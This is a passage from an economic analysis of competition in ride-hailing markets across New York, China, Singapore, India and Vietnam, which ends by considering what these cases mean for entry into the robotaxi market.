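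Jonathan Knee argued in *All Platforms Are Not Equal* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2017) that riders gain little from a car that comes in less than three to five minutes, because they often can't get to it any faster. He concluded that an app could survive in a large city with under 20% of the market, which left room for at least five apps.

Knee also estimated how long an entrant would lose money by dividing the market share it needs by the share it can gain each year. If it needs 20% and customers are so loyal that only two points shift each year, it faces ten years of losses. In ride-hailing, more than five points had shifted between the American apps within months. Waymo went from almost nothing to 15% of San Francisco's bookings in the three years after California let it charge for rides across the city, or about five points a year. At that rate, reaching Knee's 20% would take four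 years.

### The shares before and after

The 2016 New York figures come from Farber's *New York Taxis Are Still Dominating Uber* (2016), and the latest from AutoMarketplace's *NYC TLC Market Update* (2025). The earlier Indian figure comes from Storyboard18's *Rapido outsmarting ride-hailing giants; no longer Ola and Uber’s third wheel*, and the later ones from Outlook Business' *Uber Pumps ₹3,000 Cr into India Arm as Rapido Overtakes*. The Chinese figures are rough because estimates varied widely.

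| Market | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Uber and Lyft trips only | Uber 86%, Lyft 14% (April 2016) | About 75% and 25% in 2019, and close to 70% and 30% in August 2025 |
| China | Didi far ahead, with Uber somewhere between under 10% and a third (early 2016) | Didi over 90% just after the sale, and roughly 70–75% by 2024 |
| Singapore | Grab and Uber, each other's closest rival | Grab about 80% (2018) |
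| India, cabs | Ola and Uber together over 90% (about 2021) | Uber 45%, Ola 25–30%, Rapido over 20% (early 2026) |

The forecast that Uber would win three-quarters of the market was very accurate for the United States, where it has also had about that share nationally. But other companies won in China and Singapore.

### Why New York kept two

Lyft's share of Uber and Lyft trips doubled between 2016 and 2025, although Thompson's loop should have shrunk it. The concentration index for the pair fell from about 7,600 to 5,800. Lyft had enough money to match Uber's prices, and its riders waited only slightly longer. Francesco Ducci's 2020 book chapter, *Ride-Hailing Platforms*, explains more generally that the network effect probably tapers off once an app has enough drivers and riders.

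Lyft also benefited from drivers who used both apps. Rosaia found that New York's drivers were rarely available on both at the same moment, so Digitopoly overstated this point. But a driver with both apps can switch the next week to whichever offers the better bonus, so Uber couldn't keep drivers away from Lyft for long.

Knee's forecast was wrong in the other direction. Four large apps had licences in New York in 2019. Juno, which had attracted drivers by taking a lower commission, closed that November. Via, which specialised in shared rides, ended its public service in the city in 2021. Uber and Lyft are now the only high-volume companies with a licence, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026).

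Uber and Lyft's monthly trips in New York quadrupled from about 5.5 million in April 2016 to 22.1 million in December 2025. In the simple model of entry from earlier, that much growth makes room for more than twice as many firms, but the city lost half of its large apps. The pandemic and regulation are both part of the reason. The city stopped issuing most new vehicle licences in 2018, and by February 2026 it had 14% fewer licensed cars than in August 2019. A new app therefore has to win over drivers who already work for Uber or Lyft.

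The city's minimum pay rule, which began in 2019, may also have discouraged small companies. It sets the lowest pay for a trip roughly like this:

minimum pay = (minutes × rate per minute + miles × rate per mile) / utilisation

The formula divides by utilisation so that drivers are paid for their idle time. Juno and Lyft sued, arguing that this favoured Uber. If each company had to use its own utilisation rate, the smaller app would have to pay drivers 22% more for the same trip, based on the rates of 56% and 46% that Rosaia measured. The city began with one rate for the whole industry, so Juno did not have to pay this extra amount before it closed.

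The gap in utilisation has since almost disappeared. AutoMarketplace reports 55.5% for Uber and 53.2% for Lyft in the first eight months of 2025. This is encouraging for a second operator, but better matching is not the only cause. The apps also sometimes locked drivers out when there were too few requests, to avoid paying for idle time.

Both companies now also send ride requests to taxis. In one recent month, Uber forwarded over 800,000 requests in Manhattan to yellow cabs, equal to about a ninth of the trips made there by the apps' own drivers. In July, Lyft (2026) announced a similar arrangement with Curb, a taxi-booking network. Neither company shares its own drivers with the other, but the smaller app no longer has to recruit every driver itself.

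A third company, Empower, is trying to undercut Uber and Lyft. TaxiPoint cites an Obi study that found Empower's New York rides averaged $32.12 in early 2026, against $44.91 for Lyft and $46.23 for Uber. Empower is cheaper partly because it operates without a licence and doesn't collect the city's taxes and fees. Its growth shows that many riders will try a new app for a lower fare, but doesn't show that a third company could survive under the same rules as Uber and Lyft.

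### How Uber's rivals bought China and Southeast Asia

China's two largest taxi apps, Didi Dache and Kuaidi Dache, merged in February 2015 after an expensive subsidy war. The combined company raised $3 billion that September to fight Uber, which reportedly lost $2 billion in China. On 28 July 2016, the government legalised ride-hailing with rules that forbade companies from pricing below cost to drive out competitors. Four days later, Didi agreed to buy Uber's Chinese business, and Uber received a nearly 18% stake in Didi.

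The deal makes sense even for a company that could have kept competing. Ghemawat (2016), in *What Uber's China Deal Says About the Limits of Platforms*, notes general agreement that a near-monopoly would benefit both companies by increasing the market's total profit. In the entry model, two firms earn S/9 each, or 2S/9 together, while a single firm earns S/4. Merging therefore raises their total profit by an eighth, before counting the subsidies they no longer have to pay. If the seller is paid in shares, it gets part of that gain. China's near-monopoly was thus partly the result of a purchase, and we can't tell whether Uber would have kept a useful share of the market without it.

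Didi's position then weakened. In July 2021, the authorities had its app removed from Chinese app stores for about a year and a half. Map apps such as Alibaba's Gaode also began to list cars from many small ride-hailing firms on one screen. By the end of 2023, more than 300 companies had licences, and these combined apps handled over a quarter of rides. Thompson had dismissed this idea in 2014, arguing that the largest company would never cooperate, but in China the smaller companies managed without its help.

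Uber made a similar trade in March 2018, when it gave Grab its Southeast Asian business for a 27.5% stake in the company. Grab had started with taxis in Malaysia and adapted to each country, accepting cash early and offering motorcycle rides. *For Some Platforms, Network Effects Are No Match for Local Know-How* describes how Grab used cyclists to map back roads, and argues that Uber's mistake was to leave its app largely unchanged. Local knowledge probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Uber did well in many other countries with much the same app.

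Singapore's competition regulator ruled in September 2018 that the sale had substantially reduced competition. It found that Grab had about 80% of the market and that fares, after discounts, had risen by 10–15%. If Grab and Uber had previously split that 80% equally, the sale added 2 × 40 × 40 = 3,200 points to the concentration index. The regulator fined the two companies a total of S$13 million but didn't undo the deal, since Uber had already left.

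Its other orders were meant to help new competitors enter. Grab had to let its drivers and partner taxi fleets work with other apps, and to keep its old pricing method and commissions. Uber couldn't sell its rental cars to Grab without permission. The Indonesian company Gojek opened in Singapore two months later, and a smaller app, Tada, was already operating there. Riders had a choice again, though Grab remained the largest by a wide margin.

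A merger helps riders in one way, by letting drivers from both apps serve everyone. *Mergers Between On-Demand Service Platforms*, a theoretical study that cites both of Uber's sales, finds that this benefit can outweigh the loss of competition and leave riders, drivers and the companies all better off. That is less likely if many drivers already use both apps, since the merger then adds fewer cars to each. Robotaxis that take bookings only from their owner's app have no such overlap, so merging two of these fleets would shorten waits more than merging Uber and Lyft would. A robotaxi company could therefore make a better case for a merger to a regulator, unless the regulator preferred that the companies share an app instead.

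### How Rapido got into India

India also had a subsidy war. Outlook Business' *Rapido Flips the Formula of India's Consumer Tech Unicorns* describes how Uber and Ola, a local company, attracted drivers with generous pay, then cut it and took more of each fare once most rivals had gone. This is what a predatory firm would hope to do, but the worse terms left drivers looking for an alternative.

Namma Yatri, an app in Bengaluru, charged drivers a small daily or monthly fee and let them keep their fares. It lacked the money to expand quickly, so Rapido copied the idea. Rapido had run motorcycle taxis since 2015 and raised about $200 million in 2022. It charged drivers of three-wheeled autorickshaws ₹20–25 a day, then extended the same model to cabs in late 2023.

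Suppose an autorickshaw driver makes 12 trips a day at ₹150 each, or ₹1,800. At a 20% commission, the driver keeps ₹1,440. With a ₹25 daily fee instead, the driver keeps ₹1,775, which is 23% more. The driver can try this by switching on another app while staying on Uber.

In April 2025, Uber had 50% of India's cab rides, Ola had 30% and Rapido had 20%, according to Inc42's *Uber CEO Sees Rapido ‘A Bigger Rival’ Than Ola In India*. Across all vehicles, including motorcycles and autorickshaws, Rapido had about half of India's rides by early 2026 and Uber had 40%. Entrackr's *Uber CEO sees Rapido as bigger rival than Ola in India* quotes Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, calling Rapido's subscription "a smart way for them to break into the marketplace".

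Uber fought back, but Rapido kept growing. Storyboard18 reports that Uber took strict measures against drivers who used several apps. Uber's Indian company also received about $330 million from its parent in the winter of 2025–26. Its net revenue from rides had fallen by 89% in a year while its commissions before incentives stayed flat, so nearly all of the commissions were going to incentives.

By October 2026, Rapido had 94 million monthly users, Uber 40 million and Ola 22 million, according to Sensor Tower estimates in the Free Press Journal's *Rapido Now Has Over Twice As Many Monthly Users As Uber*. Ola had led the Indian market a few years earlier. Uber may still take in more money than Rapido, because user counts don't measure rides and a motorcycle trip costs much less than a cab. But Rapido says it is operationally profitable and has enough cash to expand without raising more (Business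 Standard's *Rapido eyes deeper city expansion after Supreme Court's bike taxi ruling* (2026)).

Rapido grew large in motorcycle taxis, where the market leaders were weaker, before moving into cabs with riders it already had. Tesla's position in robotaxis is a little like Rapido's, since Tesla can draw on the software, factories and customers of its car business.

### Do separate cities make entry easier?

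Most people take rides in the city where they live, whereas customers of a home-rental site want listings wherever they travel. According to Communications of the ACM, Uber's economies of scale are also mainly local, because each area needs its own drivers. Uber lost $4.5 billion in 2017 and $1.8 billion in 2018, even though it was already far larger than Lyft.

Separate local networks are usually thought to make entry easier, because a newcomer has to win only one city. In *Network Interconnectivity and Entry into Platform Markets*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) modelled a leader that serves several cities and an entrant that wants one of them. They found that whether entry is easier depends on how travellers behave and what advertising costs.

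An example with invented numbers shows why visitors to a city can help an entrant. Suppose locals take 1,000 rides a day and the leader makes $10 on each. An entrant charging $2 less would win 250 of those rides. If the leader matches the lower fare, it makes $2,000 on the 250 rides it keeps and gives up $1,500 on the other 750, so it will match. Now add 500 rides a day by visitors who use the leader because they have never heard of the entrant. Matching would then mean giving up $2 on 1,250 rides, or $2,500, so the leader does better to keep its fare and lose the 250 rides.

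For the same reason, an entrant may choose not to advertise to everyone even if advertising is free. If it stays small enough, the leader won't cut its fares.

More travel instead helps the leader keep the entrant out if advertising is expensive, or if travellers buy rides only in the cities they visit. The earlier version, *Network Structures and Entry into Platform Markets* (Iansiti and Zhu, 2018), found that a leader's profits rise as its cities become more connected. So an operator in many cities does gain something from travellers, as Thompson expected, but others may still be able to enter. The leader can also avoid the dilemma in the example by sending discounts only to riders who are likely to switch, which apps can do easily.

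Uber and Lyft left Austin in May 2016 after voters upheld a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers. Several small apps soon replaced them, including RideAustin, a local non-profit. A year later, Texas overrode the city's rule and the two companies came back. Most of the replacements closed within a few years. Small apps had entered the market easily while the leaders were away, but they struggled to survive once Uber and Lyft returned, probably because residents already knew Uber and visitors arrived with it on their phones.

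If Waymo had to leave a city for a year, its rivals might therefore gain less than they hoped. But if it left because of a crash, its comeback would be harder than Uber's, which followed a dispute over fingerprints.

### Where robotaxis are different

#### Owned cars

Rapido recruited drivers who already had vehicles and could add a second app. A robotaxi entrant can't recruit Waymo's cars that way. Rapido's $200 million would buy 2,000 robotaxis at $100,000 each. By BCG's break-even estimate, that is enough for one or two cities, whereas Rapido now operates in more than 400.

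On the other hand, a robotaxi leader can't take an entrant's cars away. Lyft's drivers may leave if it loses riders, but Zoox would keep its cars, and its remaining riders would wait less. The downward spiral is therefore weaker, and a small fleet can last as long as its owner pays for it.

Xanh SM, which started in Vietnam in 2023, is a rare example of an entrant that bought its own fleet. It hired drivers for its electric cars, and by early 2025 one market estimate put it slightly ahead of Grab, with around 40% of the country's rides. Xanh SM belongs to the rich founder of the carmaker VinFast, so it had both money and an affiliated carmaker behind it, much as Zoox and Tesla do. Its success shows that money and cars can overcome a leader's network, but not that a company without such backing could do the same.

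#### Driving software

Booking apps are fairly easy to copy. Namma Yatri built one with little money, and hundreds of Chinese companies have one. But very few companies have software that can drive without a person. Ride-hailing is therefore a poor guide to how many companies could enter the robotaxi market, and high fares would probably attract a new company more slowly than they do in ride-hailing. Rapido took about 16 months to get a fifth of India's cab market. A robotaxi developer starting from nothing would probably still be testing with safety drivers at that point. If suppliers begin to sell good driving software to anyone, the robotaxi market will become much more like ride-hailing.

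Different software also makes it harder to absorb a rival. When Didi bought Uber's Chinese business, drivers and riders could move to a single system. If Waymo bought Zoox, it could show both fleets in one app, but it would have to either retire one driving system or run both, with separate updates, spare parts and remote staff. A leader might still pay to remove a competitor, but it would get less for its money than Didi or Grab did.

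#### Safety approval

By November 2014, four and a half years after its first ride, Uber was in well over 100 cities, while Waymo was in 15 cities six years after it opened to the public in Phoenix. Uber often began service in a city and dealt with legal objections afterward, which let it reach riders first. A robotaxi leader has to expand more slowly, so a rival can be first in some cities, as Zoox was in Las Vegas.

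Rapido also spent years in disputes over whether motorcycle taxis were legal. India's Supreme Court rejected the state of Karnataka's appeal against them only in November 2026, when Rapido was already the country's largest ride-hailing company. A robotaxi company can't build up millions of riders while it waits for a ruling, because officials can order its whole fleet off the road in a single day.
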